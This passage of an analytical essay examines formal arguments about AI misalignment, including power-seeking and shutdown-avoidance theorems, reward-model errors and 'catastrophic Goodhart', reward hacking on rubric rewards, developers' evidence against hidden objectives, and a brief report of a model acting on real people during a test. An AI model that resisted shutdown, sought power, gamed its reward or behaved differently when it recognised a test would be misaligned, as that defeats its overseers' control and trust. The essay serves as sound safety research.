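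At best, the proof shows that networks whose margin is exactly the required ε have measure zero. Suppose ε is 1 and a network has a margin of 3. Because the margin changes continuously with the network's parameters, all sufficiently small adjustments leave it above 1. The network is therefore surrounded by other safe networks, which together take up a positive volume. So the theorem is false if even one network has more than the required margin.

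The paper's own experiment also suggests that safe policies don't have measure zero. Yao sampled 50,000 simple policies at random and found that 186 of them (0.372%) met a threshold for safety. If safe policies had measure zero, a random sample would almost certainly contain none. The experiment doesn't test the theorem directly, because the policies were linear and the threshold was for the probability of a hazard, but the paper presents it as support for the theorem.

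Another theorem in the paper concludes that training will almost never reach a perfectly safe network, even by moving towards one step by step. It rests on three assumptions, which the paper calls axioms. The first is that the safe networks form a set at least as thin as a line in three-dimensional space. The second is that the random starting parameters have no chance of landing in a set of measure zero. The third is that training misses sets as thin as the safe one unless it starts in one. The conclusion follows, but the third assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion. Yao defends that assumption by pointing out that a typical path through space misses a typical line, just as the paths of two aircraft rarely cross. But the path that training takes isn't typical in this sense, because training is aimed at something.

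A small example shows the difference. Suppose a model has three parameters, a, b and c, and two training examples require a + b = 1 and b + c = 1. The exact solutions form a line in three-dimensional space, which has no volume. Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts somewhere and repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Starting with all three parameters at zero, with squared error and a step size of 0.1, each step removes 60% of what is missing from both sums:

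| Steps | a + b and b + c |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.9999 |

Training never reaches the line exactly, but it soon gets as close as needed. The same happens on a much larger scale in overparameterized networks, which have more parameters than training examples. When their outputs have to match given numbers, the exact solutions typically have measure zero, so a random choice of parameters has probability zero of hitting one, but training routinely gets very close to them.

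Yao anticipates the reply that nearly safe would be good enough, and offers a theorem that impossibility results for perfect safety carry over to any positive tolerance. The proof takes a tolerance ε and a stricter tolerance δ, and states that every network within ε is also within δ. This is backwards, because a network can meet the looser tolerance without meeting the stricter one. The theorem also conflicts with its own assumption that the error changes continuously with the parameters. If a perfectly safe network exists, then all networks with close enough parameters are within the tolerance, and they take up a positive volume of the parameter space. In the example with three parameters, the settings for which both sums are within 0.01 of 1 form a thin tube around the line.

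Correcting these proofs doesn't show that safe networks are common, because a region can have positive volume and still be far too small to find by chance. The example also doesn't show that training will find a safe network, since it works only because the error measures exactly what the trainer wants. In CoinRun, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end of the level earned the same reward during training, so getting closer to a perfect score would not have helped. Whether training leads towards safe networks depends on inductive bias and on what the training signal can distinguish, and the volume of the safe region doesn't measure either.

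### How far developers can rule out misalignment

Since counting doesn't settle how likely hidden objectives are, developers have to rely on evidence about particular models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes an unusually explicit case that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely in the models it covers. It gives four lines of support: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the details of how the company trained these models, and an assessment of the models themselves. Anthropic considers that two of these, each taken alone, make such misalignment unlikely, and that the other two make it only somewhat unlikely.

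Whether the four lines of evidence together justify "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose each would miss a badly misaligned model one time in five. If the misses were independent, all four would miss it one time in 625. But if one cause, such as the model's ability to recognise tests, could make all four fail together, they might still miss it one time in five. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its case that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

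METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

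The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. The review is good evidence about how much the company's case can establish, but much weaker evidence about the models, which the reviewers did not test. A failure to rule out hidden objectives isn't a sign that they exist. But the review is hard to reconcile with great confidence that they don't, including Belrose and Pope's figure of 0.1% if one extends it to present systems.

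Other companies face the same difficulty. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have not agreed on how to test whether more capable AI systems would try to weaken human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but she finds it hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

If limited capability is the main reason to think the risk is low, that reason will weaken as models improve. Evan Hubinger, the lead author of the 2019 paper, drew a similar distinction between present and future systems in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). He called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said he was still very worried about later ones.

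## Power-seeking theorems: from most reward functions to trained agents

Worries about more capable systems often start from instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. A robot can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Some critics think this idea merely projects human drives onto machines. In response, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that in many simple environments, staying switched on is the better strategy for most goals.

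### What the theorems prove

The proofs use Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. The model has a finite set of states, and in each state the agent picks an action, which determines the probability of each possible next state. A reward function gives every state a number. An optimal agent earns as much reward over time as possible, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step.

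Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For γ between 0 and 1, the power of a state s is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of V(s) − R(s),

where V(s) is the most total reward under R that an agent starting in s can expect. They subtract R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The factor in front converts the total into a reward per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent stays in one state for ever, so its power is the average of one random number, ½. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in gets the better of two random numbers, which averages ⅔.

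The phrase "most reward functions" refers to a count. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six reward functions:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
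|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Whenever the ghost is the best outcome, swapping its value with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best. These swaps never produce the same reward function twice, so at least twice as many reward functions favour going right. The same argument works for any three numbers.

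In general, the proof requires the larger set of options to include a relabelled copy of the smaller set. Swapping the labels then turns every reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger. The result for shutdown concerns agents that maximise long-run average reward. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, and such an agent could usually settle in many other states, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

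Even in these models, seeking power isn't always optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route keeps three final states within reach and another keeps only two. The first route gives the agent more power, but it takes longer to reach the two states that both routes lead to. With random rewards, the second route is better two times out of three.

### Agents that are not optimal

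Trained agents are rarely optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli show that power-seeking theorems can rely on retargetability instead of optimality. Suppose a decision procedure has adjustable settings, such as a reward function, and some settings lead it to choose from a set of outcomes A. The procedure is retargetable from A to another set B if rearranging any such setting in a certain way makes it choose from B instead. If there are n suitable rearrangements and they never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A.

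A Pac-Man agent that always seeks the worst outcome is retargetable, as is one that picks an outcome at random, but an agent that walks into the ghost regardless of its settings is not.

Turner and Tadepalli apply this to agents trained on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores a temple. Suppose the reward depends on the items an agent holds at the end, and there is a key in the first room and a sword further on. If an agent that knows how to reach both still stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping the two values then makes it leave to get the sword. DQN, an early training algorithm, explored too poorly to get out of the first room, so no choice of values could make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, because a useful method can train agents for many different tasks.

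The prediction depends on whether the settings attach rewards to moves or to final outcomes. Suppose the player has five opening moves, four of them fatal. If the settings attach rewards to moves, most settings lead to a fatal one. If they attach rewards to final outcomes, most settings lead to the safe move, because most outcomes can be reached only through it. The theorem therefore predicts survival only for agents whose choices depend on distant outcomes.

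### An agent that may stop at any step

Suppose an agent can stop at any of 100 steps. There are 100 possible reward functions, each giving a reward of 1 for stopping at one particular step and 0 for stopping at any other. At step 1, continuing is the better choice under 99 of them. If the agent's goal were drawn at random from the 100, it would continue with 99% probability.

But a designer who wants the agent to stop immediately will choose the reward function that gives reward for stopping at step 1. If training instils that goal, the agent stops, and the other 99 reward functions are irrelevant because nobody used them. We can use an average over goals to predict what an agent will do only if the way the agent got its goal resembles a draw from those goals.

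Now suppose that training fails to instil the intended goal with probability q, and that the agent then acquires one of the 100 goals at random. The probability that it continues past step 1 is

q × 99/100.

If q is 10%, this is 9.9%. With a million possible steps instead of 100, it would still be just under 10%. So the forecast depends almost entirely on how often training fails, which the theorem doesn't address. The theorem does support the claim that when training fails in this way, the agent will almost certainly not stop when it should. Even that claim depends on the failures being random. If training tends to miss narrowly, the agent might stop at step 2 or 3, which could be harmless.

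Defenders of the theorems can point out that developers seldom want an agent that stops immediately and are more likely to reward it for finishing a task at, say, step 60. An agent with that goal has a reason to prevent anyone from stopping it at step 20. The danger then comes from the intended goal, and the designer has to add something to remove the danger, such as a reward for accepting shutdown.

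### What a forecast also needs

Turner and colleagues state that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. To reach that forecast, one needs at least four more premises:

1. Trained agents make choices in the way the theorems assume. (Bridge premise.)
2. Their goals resemble a broad draw from the possible goals. (Empirical premise.)
3. Real environments have the structure that the proofs require. (Empirical premise.)
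4. Power in the formal sense means power over people. (Bridge premise.)

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most detailed case against this forecast. His *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) raises five challenges that together bear on all four premises.

### Do trained agents pursue reward?

Thorstad calls his challenge to the first premise the wise fool problem. He writes that the argument requires agents clever enough to overpower humanity but models them with simple reinforcement learning, which leaves out the ability to weigh reasons against doing so. This objection seems hasty, because the theorems about optimal agents concern which actions earn the most reward, and an agent could use sophisticated reasoning to find those actions. The theorem about retargetability assumes even less about how an agent thinks.

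A more serious doubt is whether a trained agent pursues its reward function at all. Rewards adjust a network during training, and the network may end up pursuing something else or nothing in particular. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge this in a footnote. They suggest that different reward functions would produce different internal goals, in which case training would still be retargetable, but they call this speculation.

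Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to narrow the gap in 2023. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) explains, they considered the set of goals compatible with an agent's training and argued formally that an agent with a goal from this set is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument assumes that training gives the agent one of these goals, but it doesn't require the agent to be optimal for its training reward. According to *The Veto Variable*, it is an open question whether the most advanced systems internally represent shutdown as a cost.

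Alexander Turner, lead author of both papers, now rejects the use of such theorems to predict what AI systems will do. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he calls them "irrelevant counting arguments" and regrets the thousands of hours he spent on them. He writes that he was misled by the idea that reinforcement learning produces systems that try to maximise reward. In modern methods, he argues, reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network. He makes a similar objection to counting arguments for scheming.

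Turner's regret doesn't make the theorems false, and he does not retract the proofs. He objects to the first two premises, but his objection does not cover systems that developers deliberately train to be agentic and autonomous. He also remains worried about people directing AI agents at large-scale projects.

### Are the goals anything like a random draw?

The stopping example illustrates Thorstad's designer neutrality challenge. People want to know what will happen given the choices designers make, and a count of all reward functions ignores those choices. Turner and colleagues partly concede this. They write that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power, but that designers usually try to specify a good one, which may be hard. Thorstad replies that the claim that it is hard needs a separate argument.

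*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) reduces the five challenges to three and develops this one further. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and every alternative at 2 or less. Most ways of rearranging these values would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. The rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, and the theorems don't describe how agents acquire values.

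He compares this with a man who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. If he could also blackmail or murder her, three of his four options would be wicked, but a decent man would be no more likely to harm her. In 2024 Thorstad called the underlying problem amorality, meaning that the argument applies only to agents with very poor moral understanding or motivation.

The comparison shows that the number of bad options is not evidence of bad behaviour. But the man in it is already known to be decent, whereas a trained system's decency is the point in dispute. To support his view, Thorstad reports asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model can recognise an atrocity, but weaker evidence of how an agent would behave during a long task.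 In the UK test described earlier, Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people and organisations while pursuing an assigned task.

### Do real environments have the right structure?

The proofs require one set of options to contain an exact copy of another, and randomness easily prevents this. Suppose going left leads to one of two states on a fair coin toss, while every option on the right involves a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. Relabelling the states can't turn a 51% chance into a 50% chance, so the right side contains no copy of the left, however many options it has. Critics have therefore argued that the theorems generally don't apply to random environments. Turner and colleagues say the theorems cover such environments, but accept that irregular randomness can make the condition hard to meet.

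Critics also point to cycles, in which an agent can return to a state it has left. The theorem about which action to take applies when the choice closes off some options for good. If the agent can go left, come back and then go right, going left closes off no options. Shutdown is irreversible in these models, but engineers often restart real systems. An agent that expected to be restarted would lose less by being shut down, unless it also expected someone to change its goals while it was off.

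The problem with randomness looks less serious than the problem with cycles. If a fair coin is made very slightly unfair, the proof no longer applies, but the usefulness of staying switched on hardly changes. Turner and colleagues leave "almost similar" options to future work.

The count also depends on how one divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. In each, it might only count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. In the stopping example, dividing "stop at step 1" into 1,000 such states, each with its own reward function, would make 1,000 of the 1,099 reward functions favour stopping there.

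A defender of the theorems could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland. But then developers have an easy remedy, so the threat isn't durable, which is another of Thorstad's challenges. Alternatively, the defender could say that a sensible agent would value the sheep-counting states alike because they are so similar. That is plausible, since training might teach an agent to care about the difference between a cured disease and a finished bridge, but probably not the difference between two counts of sheep. But this defense replaces the count of states with a claim about what agents come to value. The same problem arose when the principle of indifference was applied to the cubes, whose probabilities changed with the description.

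### Is it power over people?

Thorstad's remaining challenge is premise shifting. A forecast of catastrophe requires agents to pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity, but the theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. More money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, and they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

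One agent can have power in the formal sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each therefore has complete power over the order. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, which is the case that matters for AI.

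Tarsney also gives the best partial defence of the idea behind the theorems. He allows an agent to have any goals about final outcomes, and measures its power by the range of probabilities it can give those outcomes. He proves that every agent that maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes prefers a choice that extends this range in every direction. Getting more money might be such a choice, if it improved the chance of success at anything the agent might attempt.

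This result needs no premise about how agents get their goals, so the objection from the stopping example doesn't apply. But few real choices meet its condition. Even in the stopping example, continuing past step 1 gives up the option of stopping there. Seizing power over people also rules out every outcome in which nobody seizes it, and some agents may value those outcomes most.

For many other pairs of choices, Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One choice lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table shows the expected utility of each choice for two kinds of agent:

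| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the option that protects it from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please prefers the option with a better chance of the best outcome. Ranking the two options by power therefore can't predict what both agents choose.

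Tarsney concludes that there is "at least an element of truth" in the claim that agents will seek power, but that the claim may have limited predictive use. He expects it to be more informative about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because that power would let the agent bring about almost any outcome. Given most goals, the agent would do better to take that chance, unless the attempt required a large sacrifice or its prospects were already good. In a world with many powerful actors, seeking power is riskier and the prediction is weaker. Tarsney notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry, but he offers no argument that the goals of real agents will be anything like random.

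## Reward errors: a limit theorem with a premise that was measured

The power-seeking theorems leave open how agents acquire their goals, so a forecast based on them needs a premise about that. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) also prove that training could go badly wrong under a certain condition, but they state the condition and check whether two real systems meet it. Neither seems to. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

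### Reward models and the KL penalty

Many developers train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of replies, and developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which reply people will prefer. The reward model can then score any reply, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scores contain errors, so one can write

U = V + X,

where U is the reward, V is the reply's true value and X is the error. If a reward model overrates long replies, for instance, X tends to be positive for them.

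Reward models make larger errors on unfamiliar replies, which *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) identifies as a main cause of trouble. Developers therefore usually try to keep the language model close to its starting point. Training maximises

average reward − β × KL,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved. If the starting model gives reply x with probability Q(x) and the trained model gives it with probability P(x), then

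KL = the sum, over all replies x, of P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

The formula weights each reply by how often the trained model gives it. A reply can therefore become a billion times more likely and still add little to the total, as long as it remains fairly rare.

### A large error at a small cost

Suppose a reward model overrates one strange reply by 1,000,000, and the starting model gives this reply with a probability of 10⁻¹². If training raises the probability to 0.001, the average reward goes up by about 1,000. The cost is

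0.001 × ln(10⁹) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) ≈ 0.02.

The model is hardly any more useful than before, because 999 replies in 1,000 come from the same distribution as at the start.

Even larger errors can make the same gain cheaper. In this table, an error of size x has a starting probability of 1/x²:

| Error | Starting probability | New probability | Gain in average reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1.5 |
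| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.02 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.00003 |

This works only if large errors don't become rare too quickly. Suppose instead that the probability of an error above x is e⁻ˣ. The probability of an error above about 28 is then 10⁻¹², and raising it to 0.001 adds only about 0.03 to the average reward. Raising the average reward by 1,000 would require a KL of at least 993, whichever replies the model favoured.

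A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise. Height is light-tailed, so if two strangers' heights add up to four metres, both are probably very tall. Wealth is heavy-tailed, so if two strangers own a billion pounds between them, one of them probably owns nearly all of it.

Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed starting distribution, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high average and a KL divergence from the first that is arbitrarily close to zero. They extend this result to language models, which build up a reply piece by piece. They also prove that if the starting distribution is light-tailed, a limit on KL limits the average. So if true value is light-tailed but errors make the reward heavy-tailed, some models get enormous rewards with almost no KL penalty but are no more useful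 than the starting model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove separately that the tail of the error determines whether optimising a measure can harm the goal.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but a forecast also needs the premise that training produces them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that other models can also score well and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Training reinforces replies that the model produces, and a reply with a probability of 10⁻¹² would appear about once in a trillion attempts.

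Training might still get there gradually. In one test, Kwa and colleagues added an artificial heavy-tailed error to the reward, based on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later it wrote little else, and its reward passed a billion. Throughout, the training procedure adjusted the penalty to aim for a KL of 0.5. The failure can therefore happen when researchers add a heavy-tailed error, so it matters whether real reward models have one.

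### Light tails help only with a further premise

If error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, the theorems are encouraging. As developers weaken the penalty, the true value of the best model grows without limit, provided true value has no upper bound.

The best model under the penalty multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(U/β), apart from a constant. Because U = V + X, this factor equals e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). If X is independent of V, the second factor makes large errors more common but doesn't change how common each level of true value is. The model therefore improves as much as if developers had trained it directly on true value with the same β.

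Kwa and colleagues accept that independence seems to fail in practice, and they give an example in which a weaker condition isn't enough. True value follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model makes errors only on middling replies, those with a true value between −1 and 1. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. But a very high reward now nearly always comes from a middling reply with a lucky error. If someone keeps only replies above some reward threshold, then as the threshold rises, their average true value approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because the best of the middling replies need the least luck.)

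A reader commenting on the blog post *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty* concluded that "we can predict effectively nothing without independence". That goes too far. The theorem about heavy-tailed rewards doesn't assume independence, and one can predict a lot about light-tailed errors if one knows how they relate to true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a formula for the case where V and X are jointly normal with averages of zero. Let a and b be their variances and c their covariance, which is negative if better replies tend to have lower errors. Among replies with rewards above a high threshold m, the average true value is about

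m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

Light tails are not enough to make a reward safe to optimise. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when tails are light, but they assume that true value varies more than the error (a > b), which guarantees that a + c is positive. Without that assumption, selecting for higher rewards can make the replies worse. For example, if a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the formula gives −0.25m.

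### Measuring the tails

Researchers can measure the tail of a reward distribution, just as they can measure the base rates in the fairness theorems. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter model Pythia. Each scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, the word fragments that language models use to build text. Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. These texts are the more relevant sample because the theorem concerns replies that a starting model would give.

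Starling's rewards for the Llama texts and the Pythia model's rewards for random tokens both looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. Starling's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for texts that Starling would score highly. The best one scored about 2.2, and Llama's probability of writing it was around e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A model that produced this text 1% of the time would have a KL of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Keeping only the highest-scoring one in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary texts would gain far more for the same KL. The search therefore found nothing like the gains at low KL in the table.

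This is reasonable evidence against the premise for these two models, but it has gaps. A sample of 30,000 has about one chance in 33 million of including a reply with a probability of 10⁻¹². The search covered only a small part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) report in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that a top-ranked reward model gave random tokens low scores but gave some deliberately optimised gibberish higher scores than good answers. Random samples can therefore miss whole regions of high reward.

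Connecting the measurements to the theorem also requires two premises. The first is that the reward's tail indicates the error's tail, since Kwa and colleagues measured the reward but the danger comes from the error. A light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error, though a heavy-tailed error could in principle cancel against a heavy-tailed true value. The second is that rewards get large enough, and follow a heavy-tailed pattern closely enough, for the theorem to be a good guide. Kwa and colleagues use this looser standard because a model with a limited text length can write only finitely many texts, so its rewards have a maximum and can't be strictly heavy-tailed.

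Estimating a tail is difficult even with plenty of data. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) estimated the tail index, a measure of how heavy a tail is, for toxicity scores of language models' replies. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input seemed to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Some scores also looked heavy-tailed only because they bunched just below their maximum of 1, and the heavy tails disappeared when Zhou put the scores on an unbounded scale. Zhou considers these results consistent with what Kwa and colleagues found. But an index of zero doesn't rule out every heavy tail, since some heavy-tailed distributions, such as the lognormal, also have an index of zero.

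### Over-optimization without heavy tails

In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower a model's score from a better reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this as a failure that matters in practice. The failure is puzzling if reward errors are light-tailed, because, by the theorem, light-tailed errors don't cause it when they are independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent. They also mention that the reward models in the 2023 study may have had heavy-tailed errors.

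Newer experiments show that heavy tails aren't necessary. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain. When the experimenters trained a model on medical questions, its score on a separate, more trusted measure peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its rubric score kept rising to 72%. In science, the trusted score fell 22 points from its peak. Rubric scores can't exceed 100%, so none could be an enormous outlier.

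*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more serious failure, also on medical questions. AI judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, but judges of the same kind without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. In the judges' overall opinion, training had therefore made the answers worse, which is at least as bad as the outcome that Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic. The rubric rewarded completeness more directly than it penalised long-windedness, irrelevance and factual mistakes. The problem here was how the reward's errors related to quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, with an example in which a reward that seems predictive in training lowers the share of acceptable answers.

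Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, had language models write up to 1,024 answers to each question and picked the one with the highest reward. On mathematics and multiple-choice questions, accuracy improved at first but often declined as the number of answers grew. The shape of the tail also varied considerably between prompts, so pooling many prompts could hide the difficult ones. But their rewards lie between 0 and 1, and by "heavy tail" they mean that many answers score close to 1. Their heavy-tailed prompts are therefore not evidence of heavy tails in Kwa and colleagues' sense.

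The tail measurements count against one cause of over-optimization but leave the others open, so they don't show that over-optimization is unlikely. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the result of optimization depends on how accurate the reward is among the best replies, which neither its average accuracy nor the shape of its tail determines.

### How long the measurement stays valid

Kwa and colleagues tested two fairly small reward models in 2024, and later evidence mostly agrees with their results. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) write that widely used open reward models often appear roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. To study heavy tails, they had to create them, for instance by raising rewards to the eighth power, which leaves a reward of 1 unchanged but turns 3 into 6,561. When they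 trained a model on such rewards with the KL penalty, its score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed.

The premise could still become true for other systems. The blog post *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty* predicts that heavy tails are much more likely when rewards depend on real-world outcomes, as they would for an agent that trades shares, since financial returns are heavy-tailed. The starting model matters too, because the theorem concerns the rewards of the replies it tends to give. When Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a model to exploit a reward model, very high rewards became more common than they would be under a normal distribution. If developers started further training from a model like that, the earlier measurement would no longer apply.

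Developers can also make the premise false by capping the reward. A cap rules out errors of a million, but it can introduce other errors. If the trading agent's reward stopped falling once losses reached £10,000, training would penalise a loss of £10 million no more than a loss of £10,000. The rubric experiments show that bounded rewards can still mislead.

Another option is to replace the penalty with Rényi divergence, as Zhang, Li and colleagues recommend. It imposes a much larger penalty for making a rare reply common. One version is the logarithm of the sum of P(x)²/Q(x) over all replies. For the strange reply with an error of 1,000,000, this term is 0.001²/10⁻¹², or a million, so the penalty is about 13.8 instead of 0.02. In their experiments with this penalty, the stronger reward model's scores levelled off instead of collapsing. They also prove that a fixed limit on this divergence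 limits the average reward, but only if the probability of large rewards falls faster than any power of x. The 1/x² tail in the table doesn't meet that condition, so a developer who relies on the guarantee still has to measure the tail.

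## How much confidence the conclusion should inherit

A developer who has measured the tail of a reward model's errors can be fairly confident about one premise. But most hybrid arguments have several uncertain premises, and each limits how confident anyone should be in the conclusion.

### The probability that an argument is sound

Suppose a report calculates that the chance of some catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the chance only if the report's argument is sound. The overall chance also has to allow for a mistake in the argument. For any conclusion C,

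P(C) = P(C given that the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(C given that it is not) × P(not sound).

If the argument has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and the catastrophe has one chance in a thousand of happening in that case, the second part of the sum is one in a million. The overall risk is then about a thousand times the report's figure.

The rule follows from the axioms of probability, so it applies to any argument. Ord and colleagues note that it matters most when an argument gives its conclusion a probability close to 0 or 1. Arguments that alignment is impossible do this, because their conclusion is certain if they are sound.

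Suppose someone argues from a theorem that developers will fail to align a certain kind of AI system. A reader might give a probability of 0.99 that the conclusion follows from the premises, 0.6 that the bridge premise is true and 0.5 that the empirical premise is true. The reader also thinks that if the argument is unsound, developers still have a 0.2 chance of failing. The argument is sound with probability 0.99 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.297, so

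P(C) = 1 × 0.297 + 0.2 × 0.703 ≈ 0.44.

The reader is almost sure of the proof but should still think the conclusion slightly less likely than not. The table shows what happens when one figure changes:

| Change | P(sound) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.297 | 0.44 |
| Proof certain instead of 0.99 | 0.300 | 0.44 |
| Bridge premise 0.8 instead of 0.6 | 0.396 | 0.52 |
| Empirical premise 0.8 instead of 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.58 |
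| Chance of C if the argument fails 0.5 instead of 0.2 | 0.297 | 0.65 |

Making the proof certain has almost no effect, while better evidence for the empirical premise has a large one.

Each figure is conditional on the ones before it. The 0.5 is the probability of the empirical premise if the reasoning is valid and the bridge premise is true. Estimating each premise separately and multiplying the results may give a badly wrong answer. If the two premises have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 when considered separately, the probability that both are true could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, depending on how they are related, and P(C) could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.60.

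The rule fits a normative premise less well, because people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about a standard. The conclusion is clearer if it states the standard, as in "nobody can guarantee that this system will never fail" instead of "nobody can make this system safe".

The figures are guesses, and multiplying them may give false precision, but the confidence of someone who reads a proof and accepts its conclusion is also a guess. The figures at least show which guess matters most, and some checks can improve them. For example, a bridge premise should get a figure close to zero if it fails Guerzhoy's substitution test. So should an empirical premise that has to hold exactly but that real systems satisfy only roughly.

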